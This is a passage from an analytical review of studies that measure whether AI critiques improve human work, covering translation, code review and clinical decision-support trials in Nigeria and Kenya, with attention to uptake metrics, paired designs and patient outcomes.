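*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google in which translators started from an automatic system's error marks. They kept only 48% of those marks unchanged and added nearly two new ones for each mark supplied. Their final marks agreed better with a human reference than marks made from scratch did. Their uptake was much lower than that of the developers in Tufano's study, but their result was better.

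Some of that improvement may have come from a second look, because the same translators had already marked these texts once from scratch. When translators reopened their own earlier marks, with no outside critique, they added 30% to 41% more marks. Riley and colleagues also planted false error marks. Translators kept 13% of these in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one translator kept 79%.

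The clearest recent evidence that a critique's accuracy determines whether uptake helps comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and compared several kinds of AI assistance. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when its verdict was right, against 71% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. The two effects roughly cancelled, so there was no significant overall gain on these sentences.

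People who saw only the search results and quotations did better overall (73% against 69%), and did no worse when the AI's verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident, and otherwise used a majority vote of people who saw this evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, so a team can outperform its model if people handle the cases where the model is weak.

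As people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% in the first round to 83% in the last, and by then the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. The quality gain from a critic can therefore shrink as its users improve, even if the critic stays the same.

People may also recognize a bad critique without their revisions showing it. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts saw AI ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, but rarely changed their own ratings in either case. A record of revisions would not distinguish their rejection of bad advice from their neglect of good advice.

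For code review, the newer evidence is mostly about preferences and workload. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten developers at a Swedish company tried two AI assistants. They generally preferred the one that reviewed the code first, although one developer worried about focusing on its suggestions and missing something else. Another idea from the interviews was to review the code first and then ask the AI what was missing. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order but didn't test it. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with reviews.

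Critics have improved. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 natural bugs from open-source projects. The best reviewer named 72% of them in its top five comments, up from 48% for a model released five months earlier. If developers kept 89% of the faults named by a critic with 72% coverage, they would report 64% of all faults without finding any themselves, compared with the 50% that Tufano's developers found alone. The two sets of faults aren't comparable, but a repeat of the experiment with a current critic would probably find a gain. Narrowing would still matter for the faults the critic missed.

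### Planted faults as a yardstick

Researchers who plant faults know what there is to find, so they can count what everyone missed. Without planted faults, it is easy to measure only what the critic reported. In *Counsel* (2026), for example, annotators checked only records of AI agents' work in which a model had flagged at least one error. This saved effort, but it excluded records whose errors every model had missed, so those misses could not count against the models.

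A known answer also makes ratings more consistent. OpenAI's contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique named a particular bug than about which of two critiques was better.

Planted faults are hard for people to find, too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found a quarter to a third of the faults planted in manuscripts. In Tufano's study, developers without the complete review found all the faults in only 12 of 48 reviews.

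The main worry is that planted faults may differ from natural ones. OpenAI asked contractors to plant bugs that a model critic missed in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural ones in its tests. Training mostly on planted bugs taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs, so it did better on planted bugs than its performance on natural ones would suggest.

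The mix of faults also affects scores. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A benchmark with more omissions would probably have produced lower scores. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have raised its score by flagging everything.

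A glaring planted fault could also distract reviewers from a subtle one nearby. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) checked for this in papers with four planted errors each. AI reviewers detected an error about 5 percentage points less often when the worst of the other three was blatant instead of merely clear, but the uncertainty range included zero. Because every altered paper had four errors, the test can't show whether the number of errors matters.

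Natural faults avoid some of these problems, but experimenters can use only those that someone has already found. The best reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested caught 80% of the bugs people had noticed before the code was merged and 64% of those they noticed only afterwards. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has noticed.

With either kind of fault, reviewers may make valid points that aren't on the list. Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that manual reviewers raised averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. Counting only planted faults leaves out some of what GPT-4 contributed, though most of it was minor. The raters had no score for a comment that was wrong. One of the issues they rated 1 was a GPT-4 comment that called a method's logic sound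 but suggested adding explanatory code comments, even though the code was already fairly clear.

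## The same draft judged before and after feedback

Most drafts don't come with a list of known faults, but researchers can still estimate a critique's effect on them. Someone writes a draft, reads the critique and revises, and judges then score both versions without knowing which is which.

This paired design removes many differences between cases and between revisers. A difficult case lowers both scores and a skilled reviser raises both, so these influences cancel when researchers subtract one score from the other. (The study therefore needs fewer cases than a comparison of separate groups would.)

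The gain in quality from before to after feedback includes whatever revisers would have fixed on a second look without the critique. It can also overstate the critique's usefulness if people put less effort into first drafts because they expect feedback. As the study goes on, people may learn from the critiques and write better first drafts, so some of the benefit ends up in the "before" score and the gain understates how useful the critiques are.

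### Two care plans for each patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a paired design at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The revisers were 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the main provider in places that lack doctors. Between January and May 2025, the study followed 660 patients through these steps:

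1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a note with the symptoms, a diagnosis, and a plan for tests and treatment.
2. A language model read the note and recommended changes.
3. The health worker revised the note or left it alone, and the researchers kept both versions.
4. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, wrote a separate plan, and treated the patient.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
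6. That evening or the next day, the physician reviewed the test results and rated the health worker's two notes, labeled A and B.

According to the trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), the model was o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

For the first few weeks, a software error always labelled the unrevised note A, so physicians read it first, and they were harsher on the note they read first. In the later, correctly randomised data, coming first lowered a note's chance of being rated the less harmful of the two by 7.2 percentage points. The error would have added about 7 points to the revised notes' advantage on this measure, and that advantage was only 2.8 points without the early ratings. The researchers discarded those ratings and used the ones from the 491 later patients, 450 of whom are in the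 main analysis.

Uptake was high by most measures. Health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They followed 34% of the model's recommendations, or 1.27 of the 3.76 it made per patient.

The health workers also said the feedback had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they reported an error in it for only 0.5%. The error figure is probably too low, because anyone who reported an error had to explain it in writing. In an exit survey at the end of their rotation, 10 of 18 health workers agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

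### Little change by three yardsticks

The researchers judged quality in four ways, and the table covers three: the on-site physicians' ratings, agreement with the physician's own plan, and laboratory results. The 95% intervals here were calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Yardstick | Problem | First notes with the problem | Change after feedback, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
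| On-site physicians' ratings | Any treatment error | 64% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| | Short-term harm | 52% | −1.8 (−5.1 to 1.5) |
| | Risk of long-term harm | 9% | −0.9 (−1.9 to 0.1) |
| Agreement with the physician's plan | Includes a drug the physician did not prescribe | 81% | −1.1 (−3.1 to 0.9) |
| | Omits a drug the physician prescribed | 66% | −1.4 (−3.0 to 0.2) |
| | Omits a diagnosis the physician made | 73% | −0.2 (−1.6 to 1.2) |
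| Laboratory results | Wrong treatment for malaria, urinary infection or anemia | 7% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) |

The first notes could have been improved a lot, but the physicians found almost as many errors in the revised ones. For 51% of patients, they judged the two notes equally harmful, and among the rest they preferred the revised note only slightly more often than the first.

Some details did improve. Revised notes were 2.5 percentage points less likely to lack a needed medicine and 2.2 points less likely to lack care instructions. But health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless, about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8.

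The revisions improved laboratory testing for malaria but made it worse for anemia. On balance, they removed 22 malaria tests for patients who tested negative or had no symptoms. This was an improvement because it was the dry season and few patients had malaria. For anemia, the revisions added 23 tests for patients without the condition. Among the 49 patients who had anemia, the number with a test ordered rose only from 4 in the first notes to 5 in the revised notes.

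Revision also made the plan for one malaria case worse, because the health worker misunderstood the feedback. The model's feedback was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. A log that counted any change to the relevant part of the plan would record this as uptake.

### Doctors who read only the records

The fourth measure gave a much better result. Three academic doctors from Kano reviewed the records of 59 patients, and two of them rated each patient's notes. The doctors could read both of the health worker's notes, the physician's notes and the test results, but they had never met the patients.

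The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the first note as very harmful or rated the two notes very differently. The size of the effect in this group therefore doesn't apply to patients in general. Comparing the two sets of judges is still fair because both rated the same notes.

| Effect of revision, in percentage points | Academic doctors | On-site physicians |
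|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Short-term harm | −12.5 (−21.1 to −3.9) | −5.0 (−17.2 to 7.2) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) | −6.5 (−14.3 to 1.3) |
| Rated less harmful than the other note | +25.4 (12.5 to 38.3) | −7.1 (−30.4 to 16.2) |

The academic doctors clearly favored the revised notes and the on-site physicians didn't, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the groups differ. Assuming the two groups' ratings are independent, they differ by about 32 points on which note was less harmful, with an interval of roughly 6 to 59. The 12-point gap on treatment errors is borderline and could be chance. On long-term harm, the two groups reported nearly the same improvement. The evidence that the groups disagree is therefore good for overall preference and weak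 for the other measures.

One possible explanation is that judges who see only the record reward fuller documentation. A model can detect a recorded symptom that the plan ignores, and a judge who reads the same note will look for the same mismatch. Neither can detect a symptom that the health worker never wrote down, but a physician who has examined the patient can. Abaluck and colleagues make a similar point about earlier studies, in which reviewers mainly checked whether a record was internally consistent. All 18 health workers who answered the question said the feedback had improved their record-keeping. Similarly, reviewers in a Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), preferred records written with AI assistance, but treatment failures did not fall significantly.

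Nobody measured whether documentation swayed the doctors in Kano, though, and one result counts against it. The researchers also had GPT-5 rate the harm from the notes of the larger group of patients. GPT-5 had never met the patients either, and it found no significant improvement. (It is a weak test for short-term harm, which GPT-5 predicted for 96% of the first notes.)

Blood pressure may explain more of the disagreement. When the researchers read through the cases, it seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled hypertension, whose plans the model had often changed. The paper's sample feedback is for a patient with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the model's first recommendation is to recheck and treat the blood pressure.

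The academic doctors had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risk. The on-site physicians may have doubted that a patient who came about a sore leg would keep taking blood pressure medicine. A simpler possibility is that the two groups disagreed about which health problems matter, for reasons unrelated to what each could see. The clinic's instructions to the model described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. Physicians who worked by the same priorities would give little credit for advice about it, however well they knew the patient.

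The researchers interpret the result differently in different versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract of *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, they wrote that it "highlights a gap between chart-based reviews and real-world clinical relevance". In the January 2026 version, they call it a potential disconnect and say that the academic doctors' greater expertise may explain it. This more cautious reading fits the evidence better. In the World Bank's version, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that AI support for frontline health workers is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries.

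Researchers could easily test the documentation explanation by giving the academic doctors pairs of notes that have identical plans but differ in how much they record about the patient. If the doctors predicted less harm from the fuller note, they would be giving credit for the documentation.

### Following good and bad advice

High uptake would be reassuring if health workers accepted the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5 judge whether following each recommendation would move the note toward or away from the physician's plan, and whether the health worker had followed it. The rates below are ratios of the paper's average counts and exclude recommendations whose direction was unclear.

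| Type of recommendation | Followed when it led closer to the physician's plan | Followed when it led further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which recommendations to follow. If they had picked the same number at random, they would have followed one fewer helpful recommendation for every 14 patients.

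The overall figures somewhat understate how well health workers judged the recommendations. Many of the helpful ones concerned symptoms and examination, and health workers seldom followed recommendations of that type, helpful or not. If the unhelpful recommendations had been spread across the four types in the same proportions as the helpful ones, health workers would have followed about 28% of them instead of 34%. They had some ability to judge recommendations about prescriptions and advice, but almost no ability to judge those about tests.

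This poor selectivity breaks the link between uptake and quality. Suppose each recommendation that leads closer to the physician's plan improves care by b when followed, and each one that leads away worsens it by h. Per patient, health workers followed 0.74 of the first kind and 0.44 of the second, so

before-and-after gain ≈ 0.74b − 0.44h

If they had followed every recommendation, the gain would have been 1.98b − 1.32h. When a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good (b = h), full uptake more than doubles the gain, from 0.30b to 0.66b. But when a bad change does 1.6 times as much harm, full uptake turns a gain of 0.03b into a loss of 0.14b. A clinic that saw uptake rise from 34% to 100% could not tell from its logs whether the gain had grown or become a loss.

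The same problem appears when the recommendations are split by type. Health workers followed 45% of the recommendations about tests, the highest rate of any type, but following them moved the notes further from the physician's plan on balance. They followed only 25% of the recommendations about advice to patients, but doing so moved the notes closer to the physician's plan about seven times as often as it moved them further away.

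The people who most need a critique are often the least able to judge it, which weakens the case for counting uptake, since that case depends partly on the reviser's expertise. Wu and Schunn's students, for example, were only slightly more likely to implement good comments than bad ones.

A study of 16 Kenyan clinics suggests that clinicians can accept harmful advice in the same way. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115. Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final record, even though clinicians left 62% of all records unchanged after seeing the feedback. Some of the 67 may have matched something the clinician had already written, so the 58% may overstate how often clinicians adopted harmful advice.

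GPT-5's labels in the Nigerian study also need some caution. By its count, the recommended prescription changes that health workers made moved their notes closer to the physician's plan, by a net 0.10 recommendations per patient. But a direct comparison of the drugs in the notes shows slightly more mismatches after revision, by about 0.035 per patient. Both can be true if one bad recommendation adds several drugs, or if GPT-5 counted changes that closed only part of a gap as improvements.

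An earlier count started from the faults instead of the recommendations. In slides that share the registry entry's title, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) reported an average of 3.7 differences between a health worker's first note and the physician's plan. Of these 3.7, the model made a pertinent suggestion about 0.32, and the health worker followed it for 0.12. These figures are preliminary, and the labeling later changed. They suggest that even if health workers had followed every pertinent suggestion and no others, they would have closed less than a tenth of the gap, because the model missed most of the differences, much as GPT-4 missed most of the planted faults in Tufano's experiment.

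### What the study could have missed

Nobody in the study revised without feedback. The two "arms" of 500 notes each in the registry entry are the first and revised notes for the same patients.

Other experiments suggest that reconsidering a diagnosis has a small effect. In *Think Twice*, physicians returned to difficult cases without feedback, and their average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26. Among those who returned without instructions on how to reflect, it rose from 0.21 to 0.23. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their original diagnosis in 83% of cases and were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to fix a wrong one.

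The missing control group matters less for the on-site physicians' ratings, which showed only a 0.9-point fall in treatment errors, than for the academic doctors' ratings. If rereading alone usually helps a little, the feedback contributed even less than 0.9 points. It could have contributed more only if rereading made the plans worse. In the academic doctors' ratings, a second look could account for some of the 15.8 points.

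Learning could also have hidden a benefit. In their pre-analysis plan, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) proposed checking whether the ratings of the first and revised notes converged over time, but the January 2026 paper doesn't report the result. Each health worker saw only 25 to 40 patients in the study, which limits how much they could have learned.

The health workers also knew that nobody would act on their plans, so they may have thought less carefully about which recommendations to accept. No patients were asking them for drugs, so they may have overprescribed less than usual and left the model less to correct. In 77% of cases, they said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician, so many of these cases were outside their usual work.

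The physician's plan is an imperfect standard. The physicians ordered anemia tests for only 4 of the 49 patients who had anemia, no more than the health workers did in their first notes. They ordered malaria tests for 9 of the 15 patients who had malaria, while the health workers' first notes included them for 13. If feedback led a health worker to a better plan than the physician's, the improvement would count as a failure on the agreement measure, and the physician might also judge it a failure.

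Abaluck and colleagues argue that the physician's extra information makes both notes look worse and leaves the difference between them unbiased. Their argument addresses missing information but not the physician's own mistakes. Still, the academic doctors found that the physician had made serious errors for only 2 of the 59 patients, and the laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, also showed little benefit.

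Blinding was also imperfect. When the physicians guessed which note came after feedback, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a note more favorably if they believed the model had helped with it. This probably made the feedback look slightly better than it was. Adjusting for their guesses reduced the revised notes' advantage on overall harm from 2.8 points to 0.6.

Finally, the model could use only what the health worker had written down. To test how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and ran the model again. Its recommendations about tests improved. Those that led closer to the physician's plan rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that led away from it fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its other recommendations hardly changed, and it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led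 away from the plan. Poor notes therefore explain part of the problem with tests and little of the rest, unless the physicians' notes also left out things that mattered.

A current model would probably give better advice than o1-mini did. Choosing well between recommendations would matter less if fewer of them were bad, though better advice wouldn't make health workers better at choosing.

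## Field trials that follow uptake through to patient outcomes

In the Nigerian study, nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the researchers could judge only the plans themselves. In Kenya, researchers have measured patient outcomes with a similar tool, AI Consult. It checks the records that clinicians write at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own.

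Together, the studies measured whether the tool showed an alert, whether the clinician acted on it, how physicians rated the resulting decisions, and how the patient fared. Clinicians eventually acted on many of the alerts, and physicians rated the clinicians' decisions as better, but neither of the two controlled studies found a significant benefit to patients.

### Green, yellow and red

The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians' use of it rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. They acted on the advice much less often. In their safety study of this version, Agweyu and colleagues found 547 records that raised a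 safety concern before the clinician consulted the tool. The advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%).

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. This version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reads the record so far and returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

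- Green means no concerns, and a checkmark appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a toddler with simple diarrhea. After a red alert showed that the tests had found no infection metronidazole would treat, the clinician removed the drug.

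Clinicians can also acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. If they do edit the record, the model checks it again and returns a new color. Penda built its main measure of uptake on this:

left-in-red rate = visits in which the last check of any part of the record was red / all visits

A lower rate is better. This is a fairly strong sign of uptake, because an alert clears only if the model no longer flags the revised record. But the same model writes the critique and judges the revision.

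### Shadow mode

In the 2025 study, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode": the model still checked every record, but the clinicians saw no alerts. Penda could therefore count how many visits would end in red without feedback. Google could have made the same comparison with AutoCommenter.

(Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits in the group with the tool where the paper has 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

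In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert, and the rate was only slightly lower with the tool. Without shadow mode, Penda would have known only that more than 60% of visits ended without a red alert, and could easily have credited the tool for that.

Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so bad advice wasn't the main problem. Some alerts arrived too late because the system was slow or because clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. According to OpenAI, many clinicians also ignored red alerts because they didn't realize how important the alerts were.

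Penda then fixed the delays and began a campaign to increase uptake. By the end of the study, the left-in-red rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool but was still about 40% among those without it.

Shadow mode also shows how many alerts clear without anyone seeing them. In the group without access, 45% to 50% of visits started in red and about 40% ended there, probably because clinicians filled in missing details during the visit. By the end of the study, 35% of visits in the group with access started in red and 20% ended there. If no visits turned red partway through, clinicians cleared 43% of red visits with the tool and 11% to 20% without it.

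An ordinary uptake log would include the 43% but miss the improvement in clinicians' first attempts. The share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed level among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. On these figures, the better first attempts account for about half of the 20-point gap in the left-in-red rate.

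### Rewarding a score that the critic computes

In Penda's campaign, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others every week, and clinical leaders used real red alerts as teaching cases. Penda told each clinician their left-in-red rate and their decile among colleagues. Managers praised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

Many clinicians improved a lot. The rate at the 10th percentile (where only a tenth of clinicians do better) fell from 20% to zero. But the rate at the 90th percentile got worse late in the study, perhaps because those clinicians had stopped paying attention.

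Clinicians can clear a red alert by giving better care or by writing a better record. If the model flags notes for not mentioning fever, typing "no fever" will clear the alert whether or not the clinician asked about it. Rewarding a low left-in-red rate encourages both responses. It can also penalize good decisions. One clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections in red even after the notes were updated to say that the patient was vomiting everything.

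Note length gives little sign of padding. Clinicians with the tool wrote about 100 characters more per visit than those without it at the start, 150 more when the campaign began, and 110 more at the end. Length is a crude check, though, because a false finding can be as short as "no fever", which is eight characters.

Korom and colleagues compared the final colors with physicians' ratings of the same visits. For each part of the record, the table shows the share of visits in which a physician found an error.

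| Part of the record | Last alert red | Last alert yellow | Last alert green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The color is therefore informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. But the table doesn't show that clearing an alert prevents an error, because difficult cases probably produce both more red alerts and more errors.

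A better test is whether errors fell along with the left-in-red rate. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, and after the campaign began they made 13% fewer. The reduction also grew for diagnosis (from 6% to 16%) and history (from 17% to 32%), but shrank for tests (from 14% to 10%). Judging by the reported margins of error, only the change for history is larger than chance would easily produce, and only barely. The campaign probably did more than lower the left-in-red rate, but the evidence is strongest for history, the part of the visit that depends most on what clinicians write down.

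### Physicians and models as raters

A panel of 108 physicians, including 29 from Kenya, rated 5,666 randomly chosen records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the record from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the records with the same instructions. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult after the first month.

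| Part of the record | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

These are relative reductions. Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, according to the physicians' ratings. The unusually high starting rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the results, according to *Editor's Pick*, from the University of California, San Francisco.

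The physicians often disagreed. When two of them rated the same record, their scores were within a point of each other in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the part of the record. Their agreement on whether there was any error was low, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29.

GPT-4.1's ratings showed a reduction in treatment errors about 70% larger than the physicians' ratings did, possibly because it rates more consistently. Random rating errors make a real difference between groups look smaller. But physicians disagreed almost as much about diagnosis, where the models' ratings showed nearly the same reduction as theirs. The models may instead reward the same things as GPT-4o, which wrote the alerts. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility as a case of Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it). A company that rates its critic's results with a related model could therefore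 overstate the benefit, even if that model isn't told which records involved the critic.

OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda. Blinding the physicians protects the ratings from some of the bias this could introduce.

The clinicians' opinions were again much more favorable than the other measures. They rated 12.5% of the tool's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. Of the 57 clinicians with access, 36 answered a survey, and all 36 said the tool improved their care.

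Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of quality. Patients who received medicines that a physician judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that persuades clinicians to stop prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could therefore look worse on this measure.

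### Better-rated records, similar outcomes

The larger test of patient outcomes is the randomised trial that Agweyu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians then reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group the patient's clinician was in.

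A physician panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits, and those written with the tool did clearly better. The odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as large for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes, and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50% of control records reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 63% of records written with the tool did.)

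Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favors the tool. The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect, or slight harm.

Some of the trial's other measures counted what clinicians did rather than how good the record looked, and these mostly didn't change. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and 79% when they didn't. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% and 5.5% of adults, respectively. Neither difference was significant. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

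The better ratings may partly reflect better record-keeping. The software let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, and the panel rated the final text.

### Why the adjustment reverses the result

Without adjustment, the odds ratio for treatment failure is about 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but the uneven spread of patients across clinics is a likely reason. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

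The next table uses these patient numbers with invented failure rates. Treatment fails more often at Zimmerman, and the tool reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics.

| Clinic | Expected failures without the tool | Expected failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 4% of 401 = 16.0 | 3% of 1,088 = 32.6 |
| Pipeline | 1% of 585 = 5.9 | 0.75% of 90 = 0.7 |
| Both | 21.9 of 986 = 2.2% | 33.3 of 1,178 = 2.8% |

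The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall, because most of the patients treated with it are at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion by mainly comparing patients within the same clinic.

Adjusting for clinicians can also change the result, because one clinician with many patients and many failures can have a large effect on the group's raw rate. The statistical model allows for differences between clinicians, so it gives a busy clinician less weight.

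The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since the tool didn't cause the uneven spread of patients. But I am cautious about a benefit that appears only after adjustment and isn't statistically significant. The estimates for 14 of the trial's 16 clinics also favored the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because each clinic had only about 12 failures on average and the statistical model pulls every clinic's estimate toward the overall one.

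### One thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in only 4.2%.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and didn't follow it in 23.2%. The uptake rate is therefore 19.5% or 76.8%, depending on whether partial adherence counts.

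The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians ignored 232 alerts, so even if ignoring them was always unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed the advice at least in part. Those 484 are at least 63% of the 768 responses that the higher uptake rate counts as successes. Since most of the advice was appropriate, many of these clinicians probably did too little of what was recommended.

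These rates also lack the baseline that the 2025 study had from shadow mode. Penda switched the tool off for the control group, so the trial doesn't show how many of the same changes clinicians would have made unprompted.

### Little benefit, or too few failures to see it

One reading of the trial is that AI Consult does little for patients. Physicians prefer the records, but clinicians prescribe and diagnose much as before, and treatment fails for about as many patients. The phone calls in the 2025 study fit this reading. So does the Nigerian study, in which physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement in the plans.

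Alternatively, the trial may have been unable to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that reduced treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study.

Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how many treatment failures the tool could prevent. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Even if errors caused every failure, only about one error in 28 would lead to a failure. The tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits in 2025, so it should prevent at most about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, unless it is especially good at catching dangerous errors. The trial's estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more, which is too wide to distinguish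 2.5 fewer from zero.

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may have only a small effect on outcomes. Hospitalizations and deaths were rare in the trial, with 14 in the group with the tool and 17 in the other. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events could require more than 100,000 patients.

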